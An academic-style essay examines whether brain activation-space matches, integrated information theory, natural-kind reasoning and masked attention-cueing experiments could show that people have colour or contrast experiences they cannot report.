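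Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, develops a similar answer. Biologists first identified genes by the patterns in which traits pass from parents to offspring. By studying those cases, they discovered that genes are stretches of DNA. This gave them a better test, which they can use to identify genes whose inheritance doesn't follow the original patterns and to correct the first test.

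Researchers can trust access as a sign of experience in general and still trust the brain pattern more when the two disagree. Suppose a person lacks access to a stimulus on 1,000 trials. The brain produces the matching pattern on 20 of them, and the person has an experience on 18 of those 20 but on none of the other 980. Lack of access then correctly indicates no experience on 982 of the 1,000 trials, but it is wrong on 18 of the 20 trials with the pattern. This example doesn't show that such trials exist, because nobody can yet count the trials on which a person has an experience without access.

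Block thinks the comparison with water fails because scientists were already certain that being accessible to people is no part of what makes something water, but they aren't certain that access is no part of what makes a state conscious. Shea replies that scientists have overcome this kind of uncertainty before. Biologists could once reasonably have thought that having certain DNA was what made an animal a member of its species. They now generally define species by common descent, although DNA remains a good test of membership. By contrast, the atomic number of californium helped chemists to identify the element and also turned out to define it.

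These examples show that the first premise isn't hopelessly circular, but not whether it is true of consciousness. Biologists could compare DNA with independent evidence about ancestry, whereas consciousness researchers have no independent record of unreported experiences.

Kob points out that the structural method avoids one weakness of reports. Researchers can build the quality space from colours that everyone sees clearly, so they don't have to decide whether a hesitant volunteer really saw a faint patch. But when they apply the map to an orange patch that a volunteer denies seeing, they again have to decide whether the volunteer really saw it.

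Paßler and Doerig add that researchers always compare brain activity with behaviour rather than directly with experience. They assume that under normal conditions the structure of the behaviour reflects the structure of the experience. This assumption can fail, for example if someone pressures a participant to give certain answers. But it is reasonable for ordinary colour judgements, and without it researchers would have no quality space to match with brain activity.

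### Whether a match means anything

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell's theory of what science can reveal about the physical world. If we know only that some things are related by a relation with a certain structure, we know almost nothing about them, because we can always define such a relation as long as there are enough things. Kleiner applies this objection to experience in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*.

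For example, the earlier table has four colours, with neighbours on the colour circle 1 apart and opposites 1.4 apart. We could pair red with a British 1p coin, yellow with a 2p, green with a 5p and blue with a 10p, and define the "distance" between two coins as the number in the table for their colours. The coins would then match the quality space perfectly, but we would learn nothing about them from the match except that there are four. If brain patterns matched in this way, the second premise would be true but equally uninformative.

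The obvious reply is to specify the relation before looking for a match. Suppose the distance between two coins has to be the difference in their weight. The 1p and 5p, which stand for red and green, weigh 3.56 and 3.25 grams. That makes them the closest pair, when they should be among the furthest apart. Because the match can fail in this way, a successful one would have been informative. The same is true when researchers use distances between firing rates. V1 failed to reproduce the colour circle, and V4 could have failed too.

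A weaker form of the problem remains if researchers try many relations and report only the one that matches best. If 20 independent measures of distance each have a 5% chance of matching by luck, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Kleiner thinks the problem is more serious for theories meant to apply to animals and machines. Researchers can show people which relation they mean by asking how similar two colours look. But if a system doesn't share our language, they can only describe an abstract structure and claim that the system's experience has it. That claim is empty unless they also explain what it takes for an experience to have a structure.

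Kleiner requires that something in experience behave as the mathematical relation does when the experience changes. If everything red came to look yellow, yellow things green, green things blue and blue things red, each colour would move one place around the square and all the distances would stay the same. If only red and yellow changed places, the distance from red to green would fall from 1.4 to 1. The experienced similarities must therefore stay the same under the first change but not under the second. Defining a relation isn't enough to make this true, so the requirement answers Newman's objection.

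The solution is limited when a space is so lopsided that every colour has a unique position, because no rearrangement then preserves all the relations. Adding further relations makes no difference, so the test can't fully determine which structure the experience has. The real colour space may well be this lopsided, since Rosenthal appeals to its lopsidedness to argue against the inverted spectrum. But the objection concerns theories that start from structure alone. Schier's second premise needs only a relation that researchers have fixed in advance, so it survives the objection if they fix one.

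### Other explanations of the match

V4's activity patterns might match colour experience because they are that experience, but there are several other possible explanations. V4 might send signals to a later area, where similar patterns produce the experience. Or people might use information from V4 to judge how similar colours are, while other brain activity determines how the colours look.

Paßler and Doerig would exclude some candidates by requiring that the brain use the matching structure, not just that a researcher can find it. If the closest match in a brain scan has no effect on people's similarity judgements, they think researchers should reject it.

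Paßler and Doerig also argue that activity in one area can't determine the content of an experience by itself. If a neuron fires strongly, one later area might use this as a signal that a patch is bright, and another as a signal that the patch is close. The same position in an activation space could then carry different information depending on how the rest of the brain uses it. They call this use the computational context, and think theories that locate an experience entirely within a sensory area fail because they leave it out.

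This makes the third premise more plausible and the fourth less so. If a quality is identical with a pattern that the brain uses in a certain way, a matching pattern is more than a coincidence. But the pattern for orange might then stop being an experience of orange when it is cut off from the areas that use it. A defender of Schier could answer that those areas only have to be able to use the pattern, not actually be using it, though that still ties experience quite closely to access.

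### The objection from integrated information theory

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think that researchers are wrong to compare experience with neural activity alone. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) argue in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* that the quality of an experience corresponds to the structure of causes and effects among a system's units.

Their most detailed example is the experience of space. A person looking at a page experiences regions that contain smaller regions, overlap their neighbours and combine with them into larger ones. Grasso and colleagues look for the same relations among groups of neurons. They work out which neurons' past states each group specifies as its cause and which neurons' future states it specifies as its effect. In a grid of neurons with connections in both directions, which resembles parts of the early visual cortex, a group's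 causes and effects can involve the same neurons. A large group's causes and effects can include those of a smaller group, just as one region of the page includes another.

Two systems can have the same activity but different causal structures. Suppose two connected neurons fire at 10 and 20 spikes a second. A researcher blocks the connection and uses electrodes to keep the neurons firing at the same rates. The pattern's position in activation space hasn't changed, so the experience should stay the same if it depends only on that position. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the causal structure should change the experience, even if activity and behaviour remain comparable.

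Paßler and Doerig reject causal structures as a match for experience because such structures can't influence behaviour in a way that preserves the similarities. Later brain areas receive signals from neurons, not information about how those neurons are connected. If changing the connections left activity and behaviour the same, people would give the same similarity judgements as before, so researchers couldn't use those judgements to test IIT's prediction. IIT's supporters would have to allow reports to change while other behaviour stays the same, but the changed reports would need different activity somewhere in the brain.

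Grasso and colleagues don't yet offer a practical alternative for colour. They suggest that small groups of densely connected neurons could account for colours, but describe this part of their work as a proof of concept. Still, they identify a gap in Schier's argument. A match with neural activity can't show that the activity is what matters for experience, because the causal structure that produces the activity was present in every case the researchers used to find the match.

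### Whether unconscious processing has the same structure

The fourth premise is partly a matter of logic. If experiencing orange is identical with a certain brain pattern, neither can occur without the other. But researchers have to establish that the experience is identical with the pattern alone, rather than with the pattern plus something else that was present whenever people reported it.

Philosophers distinguish between the *core* and the *total* neural correlate of an experience. The total correlate is everything that together suffices for the experience, and the core is the part that makes it an experience of orange rather than green. Phillips uses this distinction to explain how the frontal lobe might be necessary for colour experience even if its activity is the same for every colour. A matching activation space could identify the core, but it couldn't show that the rest of the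 total correlate was present during the masked flash.

Theories of consciousness disagree about what experience might require besides a matching brain pattern. Dehaene and Naccache use the global workspace theory to distinguish three kinds of information: information that can never enter the workspace, information that is in contact with it and would become conscious if the person attended to it, and information that is in it now. They count only the third kind as conscious, but Block thinks the second plausibly is too. V4's response to an orange patch that somebody isn't attending to could be of the second kind.

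Fleming and Shea divide workspace and higher-order theories into "full-content" and "lean" versions. On a full-content theory, a colour becomes conscious only after another part of the brain represents it again. On a lean theory, the sensory pattern needs some further process, but its content doesn't have to be copied.

| Theory | What a sensory pattern needs to become conscious | Is V4's pattern for orange enough? |
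|---|---|---|
| Local | Activity within sensory areas, on some versions with feedback | Yes, with any feedback the theory requires |
| Full-content workspace | A second representation of the colour, broadcast across the brain | No |
| Lean workspace | Sharing across a broad network | Only if the network shares it |
| Higher-order thought | A thought about the sensory state | No |
| Lean higher-order | A signal that marks the pattern as reliable | Only with this signal |

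Schier's argument therefore works under a local theory such as O'Brien and Opie's, provided V4's pattern is stable. Under the other theories, the pattern might show what colour the volunteer would have experienced, but not that they experienced it.

Researchers could look for differences in structure between conscious and unconscious processing. Fleming and Shea list this as an open question and cite little evidence on it. The most relevant finding comes from binocular rivalry in monkeys, where information about seen and suppressed faces occupied different "subspaces", or sets of directions in the activation space.

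Different subspaces can have the same structure. Suppose three seen faces vary only along the first two dimensions of a four-dimensional space, at (0, 0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Their distances are 3, 4 and 5. If the same faces vary only along the other two dimensions when suppressed, at (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4), the distances are the same. RSA would show a perfect match between the two sets of distances, but a program trained to recognise the seen faces could fail on the suppressed ones.

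If the finding holds for colour, researchers should look at where a pattern lies as well as its distance from other patterns. A masked orange stimulus might produce the right distances in the wrong subspace, which would suggest unconscious processing. But researchers would have learned which subspace goes with experience from cases where they could already infer what was seen, so the original puzzle would apply to that discovery too.

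Fleming and Shea also mention preliminary evidence that patterns of activity are more stable when people consciously perceive something. In recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains, the differences between patterns in visual areas stayed much the same while the patients kept looking at a picture, even though overall activity fell. Responses in the frontal lobe were briefer. This suggests that the relations between sensory patterns last about as long as the experience does, as a local theory would predict. The result doesn't exclude a lean theory, because a signal that the pattern was reliable could have continued too.

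A more direct test would be to scan V4 while people view eight masked hues that they can't detect. If the colour circle disappeared, that would be some evidence that it depends on awareness. But masking also weakens the brain's response, and noise could hide the circle even if the underlying structure were unchanged. It would be more interesting if the circle remained, but that wouldn't settle the dispute, because a workspace theorist would conclude that unconscious colours have the same structure as conscious ones, while a local theorist could conclude that people had experienced colours they couldn't report.

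### Why an undetectable inversion escapes the method

Even if researchers could show that the volunteer had a colour experience, they might be wrong about what it was like. In the four-colour square, swapping red with green and yellow with blue preserves all the distances. If two people's experiences differed in this way, as in Locke's inverted spectrum, their similarity judgements would be identical, and their neural activation spaces would match those judgements equally well. Researchers using the method would wrongly conclude that tomatoes look the same colour to both people.

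Researchers can't pair the neurons of two brains, so they can't check directly whether one person's pattern for tomatoes is the other's pattern for grass. Instead, they compare the distances between patterns within each brain. Those distances don't change when a space is rotated or reflected, so this comparison can't detect the inversion either.

Because the full colour space is lopsided, the method would miss fewer inversions. But if two people's experiences could differ in quality while all the relations among each person's experiences stayed the same, the method would still miss that difference. Structuralists deny that such a difference is possible. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* proposes using IIT to describe the internal structure of each experience, which similarity judgements leave out.

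The inversion shows that a match between spaces is compatible with more than one assignment of qualities to patterns. An identity theorist could argue that two people with exactly the same brain states must have the same experiences. This may be true, but it follows from the identity theory and can't be used as evidence for it.

The problem is less serious for the masked flash, because the researchers are comparing two states of one person. They want to know whether the flash gave the volunteer the same kind of experience that he or she reported as orange a few minutes earlier. They can answer this without knowing whether orange looks the same to anyone else, as long as the volunteer's qualities didn't change places in the meantime.

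### Consciousness as a natural kind

Shea's proposed solution to the methodological puzzle doesn't depend on a single match. It relies on natural kinds, which in Shea's broad sense are natural properties that let us infer many features of a thing from a few. Psychologists discovered two such kinds by studying people who had lost some ability to use language. One group understood speech but spoke with difficulty, while the other spoke fluently but understood little. Each group's symptoms went together because each group had damage to a different part of the brain.

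Researchers would begin with people who are probably conscious of a stimulus, judging by their speech, deliberate choices, planned actions and later memories, all of which are fallible evidence. They would then look for what else these people can do with the stimulus and what brain activity occurs with it. In one version of the word-completion task, people briefly see "frigid" and then have to complete "fri" to make any other word. People who were conscious of "frigid" can write another word, such as "fright", whereas those who weren't tend to write "frigid".

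Another test uses a tone and a puff of air to the eye. If the puff comes while the tone is still playing, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they can report the connection. If the puff comes shortly after the tone has stopped, they seem to learn only if they can report it. There is no obvious reason why the short gap should require access, so Shea thinks this kind of learning might depend on experience itself. A matching activation space could be another test.

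The last step, as in the strategy of Bayne and colleagues, is to find out which tests tend to give the same result. If they all tend to agree and one underlying mechanism explains them, that would be good evidence that experience and access always occur together. If the tests form two groups that sometimes give different results, and only one group depends on access, the other might depend on experience. The volunteer's masked flash could then be a case of experience without access if it passed most of the tests in the group that doesn't depend on access.

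This improves on Schier's argument because a false match in V4 would be only one misleading result among many. Shea also argues that experience would probably have some effects that don't pass through access, just as you can still see the silent partner in a comedy act even if you can hear only his colleague. It would be surprising if a separate brain process affected only the mechanism of access.

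### Phillips's doubts

Phillips doubts that researchers could agree on a starting sample, because those who trust reports would collect different conscious and unconscious cases from those who trust forced choice. The test with the gap after the tone looks like a sign of consciousness mainly to researchers who trust reports. Researchers who started with a different sample might find a different number of groups.

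Finding a single group might also mean less than it seems. Phillips compares access to Dennett's "fame in the brain". No single mechanism makes people famous, and perhaps none makes information accessible or conscious. Researchers could then find a single mechanism for access but not for experience, simply because experience has many causes.

If researchers find two groups, Shea would take this as some evidence that the first reflects experience and the second reflects access. The most serious doubt, which Phillips raises, is that the first group could instead reflect "preconscious" processing, with experience and access both belonging to the second. Workspace theorists already believe in preconscious processing, so they would have no reason to be surprised by two groups.

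How much finding two groups matters depends on what each side expected. Suppose the two views are equally likely at first, and researchers would find two groups 90% of the time if experience is separate from access, but 60% of the time if it isn't. Finding two groups then raises the probability that experience is separate from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. If workspace theorists also expected two groups 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

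Shea anticipated the problem and argued that the word "conscious" refers to whatever makes our ordinary inferences about consciousness succeed, and that the first mechanism would account for some of those inferences. Phillips answers that the second mechanism would account for others, so the same reasoning supports calling it conscious too. This reply is convincing as long as the two mechanisms normally occur together. Shea's argument would be stronger if a test that everyone accepts as a sign of experience turned out to depend only on the first mechanism. Shea gives the example of someone who later remembers a stimulus that was never generally accessible at the time. Even then, the memory might be conscious although the original processing wasn't.

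The natural-kind strategy is still a better basis for inferring unreported experience than a match alone, because it would show whether the match occurs alongside other signs of consciousness. Phillips argues only that nobody currently knows how to answer the question, not that science never could.

### Changing the brain's activity

Fleming and Shea propose experiments that change the activation space instead of just recording it. Some would test the whole-structure account, on which every colour a person could see affects how a single patch looks. Researchers might silence the neurons that distinguish reds, then use stimulation to recreate the exact pattern a blue patch used to produce. This step matters because removing part of the space could also distort the pattern for blue, and that alone could change the experience.

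Fleming and Shea compare the two possibilities to cutting a piece out of a map. If the map is rubber, the remaining places can move, as when the pattern for blue changes. If it is paper, they stay where they are, but the map shows less about how they relate to everywhere else. The whole-structure account predicts that blue will look different even in the second case.

If blue looked different, local theories and lean versions of the others could explain it, because the sensory area contains the whole structure. Full-content theories would have more difficulty, since the brain areas that represent the colour a second time would have to copy the structure of the entire colour space. If blue looked the same, the result would do little to distinguish the theories, because all of them could explain it.

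An experiment by Song and colleagues provides some support for the whole-structure account. They used training intended to strengthen the connections between neurons for two places in the visual field. Afterwards, distances between other, untrained places looked different too. A supporter of IIT would also expect roughly this result. But the researchers didn't recreate the original patterns of activity, so the training may have changed how people saw the distances by changing those patterns.

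Other experiments would interfere with the frontal lobe. Researchers can identify pictures from activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex even when the pictures appear in a rapid stream, so the area carries detailed visual information. Fleming and Shea say it is unclear whether this information preserves the similarities that people perceive. The prefrontal code can stretch or shrink a dimension depending on whether it matters for the task, whereas sensory areas are less flexible.

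Full-content theories predict that a similarity in the sensory area won't be part of the experience unless the second representation preserves it, although it may still affect behaviour. To test this directly, researchers would have to control both areas at once. A simpler test is to disrupt the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, or study people with damage there, and see whether similarity judgements change. If orange began to look as close to green as to red, that would favour theories on which the frontal lobe helps determine how colours look, provided the disruption hadn't just made people worse at comparing them. If the judgements stayed the same, that would support local and lean theories.

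One prediction could help to separate lean higher-order theories from local ones. Suppose two neurons usually fire at 10 and 14 spikes a second, and noise adds 3 to both on one trial and subtracts 3 from both on another. Each neuron's rate is unreliable, but the difference between them is always 4. Fleming and Shea suggest that a mechanism that marks reliable patterns might make the features the two neurons encode conscious together, because their relation is stable. If the noise affected each neuron separately, both features might stay unconscious. Researchers could use stimulation to vary whether the noise is shared, while keeping its amount the same, and test whether people notice the stimulus more often when the noise is shared. A positive result would favour the lean theory, although a local theorist might reply that stable patterns are easier to report.

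None of these experiments could by itself show that the volunteer experienced the masked orange patch. If researchers blocked the signal that marks V4's pattern as reliable and the volunteer stopped reporting orange, a lean higher-order theorist would conclude that the experience had stopped. A local theorist would also expect the reports to stop, because the volunteer could have lost access to the colour while still experiencing it.

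## Match-to-target: testing for appearance in stimuli the subject cannot detect

Carruthers and colleagues call their second proposal a "match to target approach". They don't define the name, but the procedure makes its meaning fairly clear. The approach needs no brain recordings and uses people's choices between two stimuli to look for appearances they can't report. One stimulus, the standard, stays the same throughout the experiment, while the other, the test, changes from trial to trial. The researcher finds the value at which the test matches the standard, then checks whether attention changes that value. Unlike in colour matching, participants only choose between the stimuli and never adjust them.

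### The task with visible patches

The proposal adapts a task from Carrasco, Fuller and Ling (2008), in *Transient attention does increase perceived contrast of suprathreshold stimuli*. The stimuli are Gabor patches, which are blurry stripes that fade into a grey background. If the lightest stripe has luminance L₁ and the darkest L₂, then

contrast = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

A patch whose luminance varies between 79 and 121 therefore has a contrast of 42/200, or 21%. Each trial has five steps:

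1. The participant looks at a mark in the middle of the screen.
2. A small black or white cue appears for 67 milliseconds, either at the mark or to its left or right.
3. The cue disappears, leaving only the mark for 53 milliseconds.
4. Two patches appear for 40 milliseconds, one on each side of the mark.
5. The participant reports which way the stripes tilt in the patch with the higher contrast, guessing if necessary.

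The cue attracts transient attention, an automatic response to a sudden event. This response peaks about 120 milliseconds after the cue appears, when the patches are shown, and is gone by about 250 milliseconds. The sequence is too quick for people to move their eyes to the cue. The cue's position is random, so it gives no information about which patch has the higher contrast.

The researcher plots how often people choose the test patch at each contrast. With visible patches, the curve rises from near 0% to near 100%. The contrast at which it crosses 50% is the point of subjective equality. The researcher treats the patches as matched at this point, because people are equally likely to choose either.

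When the cue appeared in the middle, the patches matched when both had a contrast of 21%. The test patch matched the standard at a lower contrast when the cue appeared on the test patch's side, and at a higher contrast when it appeared on the standard's side. An earlier experiment by Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) shows how large such shifts can be. The matches for the finer of two stripe patterns were as follows.

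| Contrast of the cued patch | Contrast of the uncued patch that it matched |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6% |
| 6% | 8.5% |
| 16% | 22% |
| 22% | 28% |

Carrasco and colleagues concluded that attention makes a patch look higher in contrast. Psychologists had argued about this since the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz thought that attention intensifies sensations and Gustav Fechner disagreed. Researchers have since reported similar effects on the apparent saturation of colours, the rate of flicker, and the size and speed of moving patterns.

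### A change in appearance or a change in choice

A cue could also make people choose a patch more often without changing how it looks. Suppose the standard has a contrast of 22%. If the cue makes the test patch's contrast look 6 percentage points higher, people will choose the two patches equally often when the test is at 16%. The same result would occur if the cue left the patch looking the same, but people chose the cued patch unless the other looked more than 6 points higher.

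Schneider (2008), in *Attention biases decisions but does not alter appearance*, written with Marcell Komlos, expresses the problem in terms of signal detection theory:

P(choose the cued patch) = Φ((Δ + β − C) / σ)

Here Δ is the actual contrast of the cued patch minus the other patch's, and β is the boost that attention gives to the cued patch's apparent contrast. C is the criterion, or how much higher the cued patch's contrast must look before the person chooses it, and σ is the noise level. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Only the difference between β and C matters, so a boost of 6 with a criterion of 0 produces the same curve as no boost with a criterion of −6. More trials of the same task can't separate β from C. Schneider and Malik (2021) still maintain that researchers need a different task.

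In 2004, Carrasco and colleagues used two controls to rule out bias. In one, the patches appeared 500 milliseconds after the cue, when transient attention should have faded, and the shift disappeared. In the other, participants had to pick the patch with the lower contrast. A preference for the cued patch would have made them pick it more often, but they picked it less often.

These controls count against a fixed preference for the cued side. They don't exclude a bias that comes from attention itself, which would fade as attention does. Schneider suggests that attention makes the cued patch stand out, and that people then judge it to have the higher contrast. When asked for the lower-contrast patch, they could make the same judgement and choose the other patch. The long-gap control may also be less clear than it first seemed. *Emotion and anxiety potentiate the way attention alters visual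 appearance* describes a version with 20 people in which the cue had no statistically significant effect on perceived contrast after 500 milliseconds, although a Bayes factor of about 16 favoured a small effect.

In 2008, Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt reproduced the 2004 result but attributed it to guessing. They proposed that when patches are hard to see, a cue leads people to believe that something appeared beside it. The effect disappeared with higher-contrast patches. In a detection task, the cue changed people's bias but didn't increase their d′. A cue that came after the patches had the same effect as one that came before. On trials with no patch, people responded as if something were at the cued location.

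Carrasco and colleagues replied that these patches were much less visible than their own. They found that a cue raised the apparent contrast of a high-contrast patch if it came before the patch but not if it came after. This is good evidence against guessing when patches are easy to see. However, the 2004 paper described its 6% patches as near threshold, so the reply defends the 22% results better than the 6% results. Carrasco and colleagues also accept that guessing could explain results with barely visible patches. This is a problem for the masked test, which would use patches that people can't detect at all.

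### Asking whether the patches are equal

Schneider and Komlos showed fourteen people the same kinds of display in three sessions. In one session they chose the patch with the higher contrast, in another they also reported its tilt, and in another they said whether the two patches had equal contrast.

Suppose people say "equal" whenever the difference in contrast seems smaller than 6 percentage points, and the noise in that perceived difference has a standard deviation of 6 points. If a cue adds 6 points to apparent contrast, people should answer "equal" most often, 68% of the time, when the cued patch has 16% contrast and the other has 22%. That rate should fall to 48% when both have 22% contrast. If the cue affects only which patch people choose, the peak should stay where the actual contrasts are equal. A stricter limit for "equal" would lower the peak without moving it.

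When people chose the patch with higher contrast, they treated the cued one as significantly higher in contrast than it was at all five contrasts tested, from 15% to 35%. When they judged whether the patches were equal, the cue had no significant effect at any contrast. The results of the two tasks also differed significantly at nearly every contrast. In a further experiment, people learned which question to answer only after the patches had gone, so they couldn't have paid attention differently for each question. The cue's effect on choices of the higher-contrast patch was weaker, and significant only at 15% and 20%. The cue again had no significant effect on equality judgements.

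The equality task also has a weakness, because people might not treat differences in both directions alike. Suppose they accept the cued patch as equal when it seems anywhere from 6 points lower to 12 points higher. The peak then moves by 3 points, which could hide a real boost of 3 points. Schneider recognises this but argues that unequal limits would make the curve lopsided. In Schneider's own model, however, they would only shift the curve sideways without changing its shape. Even so, people would need some reason to apply different limits to the cued patch, and Schneider could reasonably call that a decision bias too. Defenders of the original finding have also criticised the equality task as prone to bias, and say that their own results with it fit a change in appearance.

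Schneider and Komlos's results changed little when the tilt question was added to the choice of the higher-contrast patch. This bears on whether the original 2004 task avoids reports. Its instructions asked about the patch that "looks higher in contrast", so participants had to compare how the patches looked and signal the result through the tilt. When the patches are visible, this is close to reporting a comparison without words.

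### Light from the cue, and patches that look weaker

The cue might also affect the patch directly, because it puts a light or dark spot nearby. Schneider (2006) found that a dark cue reduced the apparent contrast of barely visible discs and a light cue increased it. Ling and Carrasco (2007), in *Transient covert attention does alter appearance*, tested this explanation by reversing the brightness of the cue and found that this made no difference with clearly visible striped patches.

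It is also unclear how much of a cue's benefit comes from concentrating attention on one place. Solomon and Morgan (2018) describe an experiment by Wright in which cues sped up responses about equally whether they marked two, four or all eight possible positions. The benefit is weaker when the cue and the target are shown to different eyes, which suggests part of it arises early in vision, before the brain fully combines the two eyes' signals. Researchers could therefore show the cue to one eye and the patches to the other, to reduce any direct interaction between them.

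*Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance* (Zhang, Cai and Zhou, 2019) reports the result that a decision bias explains least well. Participants learned only after the patches had gone whether to choose the higher or the lower contrast. Attention raised the apparent contrast of a 22% patch to about 27%, but lowered that of a 60% patch to about 52%. If people took the cued patch to be the higher one, its apparent contrast should have risen in both cases. Schneider had pointed out that the changes reported up to 2008 all made the attended stimulus stand out more, whereas the drop for the 60% patch makes it stand out less.

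Attention therefore probably changes the appearance of clearly visible patches, although nobody has fully explained why equality judgements in Schneider and Komlos's experiment didn't reveal the change. This matters for the masked test because, if the shift with visible patches comes from how people decide, the same shift with masked patches would not be evidence of how the masked patches look.

### Attention guided by shapes that people can't see

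The proposal must also take into account research on stimuli that people are not aware of. Carruthers and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Norman, Heywood and Kentridge, who showed people an array of striped patches that flipped rapidly between vertical and horizontal. Some patches formed rectangles because they flipped out of step with the rest, making them horizontal whenever the background was vertical. People saw flickering patches but no rectangles, and couldn't guess better than chance whether a display contained any.

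The researchers then drew people's attention to one place with a cue and asked them to identify the colour of a target. People responded faster when the target was in the same hidden rectangle as the cue than when it was equally far away in a different one. This is the usual effect of attending to an object, so the rectangles seem to have guided attention even though nobody could see them.

The experiment supports the proposal only in part. The evidence that people performed at chance was a d′ not significantly different from zero, which is weaker evidence than a suitable Bayes factor would be. People could also see every patch in the array and missed only how the patches were grouped. In the masked test they wouldn't be able to see the patches themselves, and the brain's signals for them might be much weaker.

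The result also raises a doubt about the next step in the argument. The hidden rectangles changed how fast people responded, apparently without looking like anything. If unseen shapes can interact with attention without having an appearance, unseen patches might also shift people's choices without having one.

### The masked version

Carruthers and colleagues would keep the cue, the two patches and the question about tilt, and add a mask that makes the patches undetectable. To check that the mask works, they would ask people whether they saw a patch and also make them guess whether one was present. They would analyse the guesses with Bayesian statistics.

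They predict that if an experience can have phenomenal qualities independently of its cognitive function, the cue can shift people's choices just as it does with visible patches. If it can't, people will choose at random, because they have nothing to base a choice on.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between these outcomes. Suppose the standard has a contrast of 22%, a cue adds 6 points to apparent contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6 points. The table shows how often people would choose the test patch.

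| Contrast of the test patch | Visible, cue in the middle | Visible, cue beside the test | Visible, cue beside the standard | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 16% | Under 1% | 50% |
| 16% | 16% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 22% | 50% | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 28% | 84% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 34% | 98% | Over 99% | 84% | 50% |

When the patches are visible, each cue position has one contrast at which people choose the test half the time. People who guess randomly do so at every contrast, so a result of 50% doesn't show that two patches match. Fitting a rising curve to noisy guesses may still produce a 50% crossing point for each cue position. These points will usually differ by chance, and a researcher could mistake the difference for an effect of attention. A curve that clearly rises with contrast and moves sideways when the cue moves would be better evidence.

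A preference for the cued side would produce a different result. If people who see nothing choose the cued side 70% of the time, they will choose the test on 70% of trials when the cue is beside it and 30% when the cue is beside the standard, whatever the test's contrast. Plotted against contrast, both lines are flat, and moving the cue shifts them up or down.

With weak signals, however, a sideways shift is hard to tell from a vertical one. Suppose masking has the same effect as multiplying the noise by ten. People would then choose the test on 42%, 46%, 50%, 54% and 58% of trials at the five contrasts with the cue in the middle, and on 46%, 50%, 54%, 58% and 62% with the cue beside the test. Each set of figures lies on a straight line, and moving that line sideways by 6 points of contrast looks the same as moving it up by 4 percentage points. Researchers would need a separate measure of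 people's preference for the cued side, and thousands of trials to detect such a small difference reliably.

### A rising curve conflicts with invisibility

Even a shallow rising curve would show that people can pick the higher-contrast patch slightly more often than chance. Anyone who can do that should also be able to tell a patch from a blank. Suppose people choose a masked 34% patch over a masked 22% patch on 58% of trials. A blank has zero contrast, so it differs from the 34% patch more than the 22% patch does. If the internal evidence increases with contrast, people should choose the 34% patch over a blank on at least 58% of trials, and the 34% patch would then fail the forced-choice test of invisibility.

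The proposal has a serious problem. For a positive result, information about contrast would have to influence a deliberate choice between two patches without influencing a very similar choice between a patch and a blank. Standard signal detection theory gives no reason to expect that. Carruthers and colleagues expect random choices only if phenomenal qualities depend on cognitive function, but people who truly can't detect the patches should choose at random either way.

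If the detection test is too weak, researchers might still get a rising curve from people who seemed unable to detect the patch. Guesses about whether a patch is present can underestimate sensitivity if the person's criterion varies. A cue can also make a patch easier to detect. In Carrasco and colleagues' 2004 experiment, a patch at 3.5% contrast, normally below threshold, matched a 6% patch at threshold when a cue drew attention to the fainter one. If researchers checked visibility without cues, they could count a patch as invisible even though people could detect it during the main task.

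The check should therefore make people choose between a patch and a blank, using every contrast and cue position in the main task. Jimenez and colleagues describe the general rule that a test of awareness must concern the information that affects performance and be as sensitive to it as the performance measure is. They also warn that people may see something and forget it before they are asked whether they were aware of it.

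The tilt answers help with this last problem because they come from the same trials as the choices. People who see nothing should get the tilt right half the time, whereas Schneider and Komlos's participants, who could see the patches, were right about 94% of the time. If people were right on 60% of masked trials, they would have picked up some information about the stripes, so it would be hard to claim that the patches were undetectable. We would learn less from chance performance on tilt, since someone might notice a stronger smudge on one side without seeing any stripes.

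Under the strict standard, a positive result should hardly ever occur. Researchers could relax the standard and require only that people deny seeing the patches. A rising curve would then be quite possible, since people often guess better than chance about things they say they didn't see. But a sceptic could explain the curve by saying that people were faintly aware of the patches and had a strict criterion for reporting them, as Phillips argues about blindsight.

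### From a shift to an appearance

If researchers nevertheless found a rising curve that moved with the cue in people who passed every check, Carruthers and colleagues would take it as some evidence of appearances without awareness, because attention has the same effect on patches whose appearance people can report.

However, the same effect can have a different cause. In word-completion experiments, a masked word influences people's answers, but most researchers think the brain processes the word unconsciously. Masked patches could also influence people's answers through unconscious processing.

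Carrasco and colleagues' explanation of the shift shows how this might happen. They think that attention increases "contrast gain", meaning that a neuron needs less contrast to reach the same level of activity. Suppose a neuron normally fires 10 times a second for a 16% patch and 14 times for a 22% patch. With attention, it might fire 14 times for the 16% patch. Any process that chose between the patches by comparing firing rates would then treat them as equal. This explanation doesn't require the subject to be conscious of either patch.

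An artificial neural network shows the same kind of shift. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network that received two patches and a cue and had to pick the patch with the higher contrast. The standard patch had a contrast of 0.10 in arbitrary units. The test patch matched it at 0.10 with a neutral cue, at 0.09 when the cue marked the test patch, and at 0.11 when it marked the standard. Anyone who doubts that this network has experiences should also doubt that such a shift alone shows experience in people.

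Carruthers and colleagues could answer that researchers accept such a shift as a change in appearance when the patches are visible. But people can say that they see visible patches, which gives researchers an independent reason to think the patches look like something, and researchers don't have that reason when the patches are masked.

### What random choices would show

Random choices would also be hard to interpret. They might mean that undetectable patches have no appearance, or that the mask had weakened the brain's signals too much for attention to have a measurable effect. Experimenters would also need to choose the contrasts carefully. If attention strengthens low contrasts and weakens high ones, as Zhang and colleagues found, it should have little effect at some contrast in between, even on visible patches.

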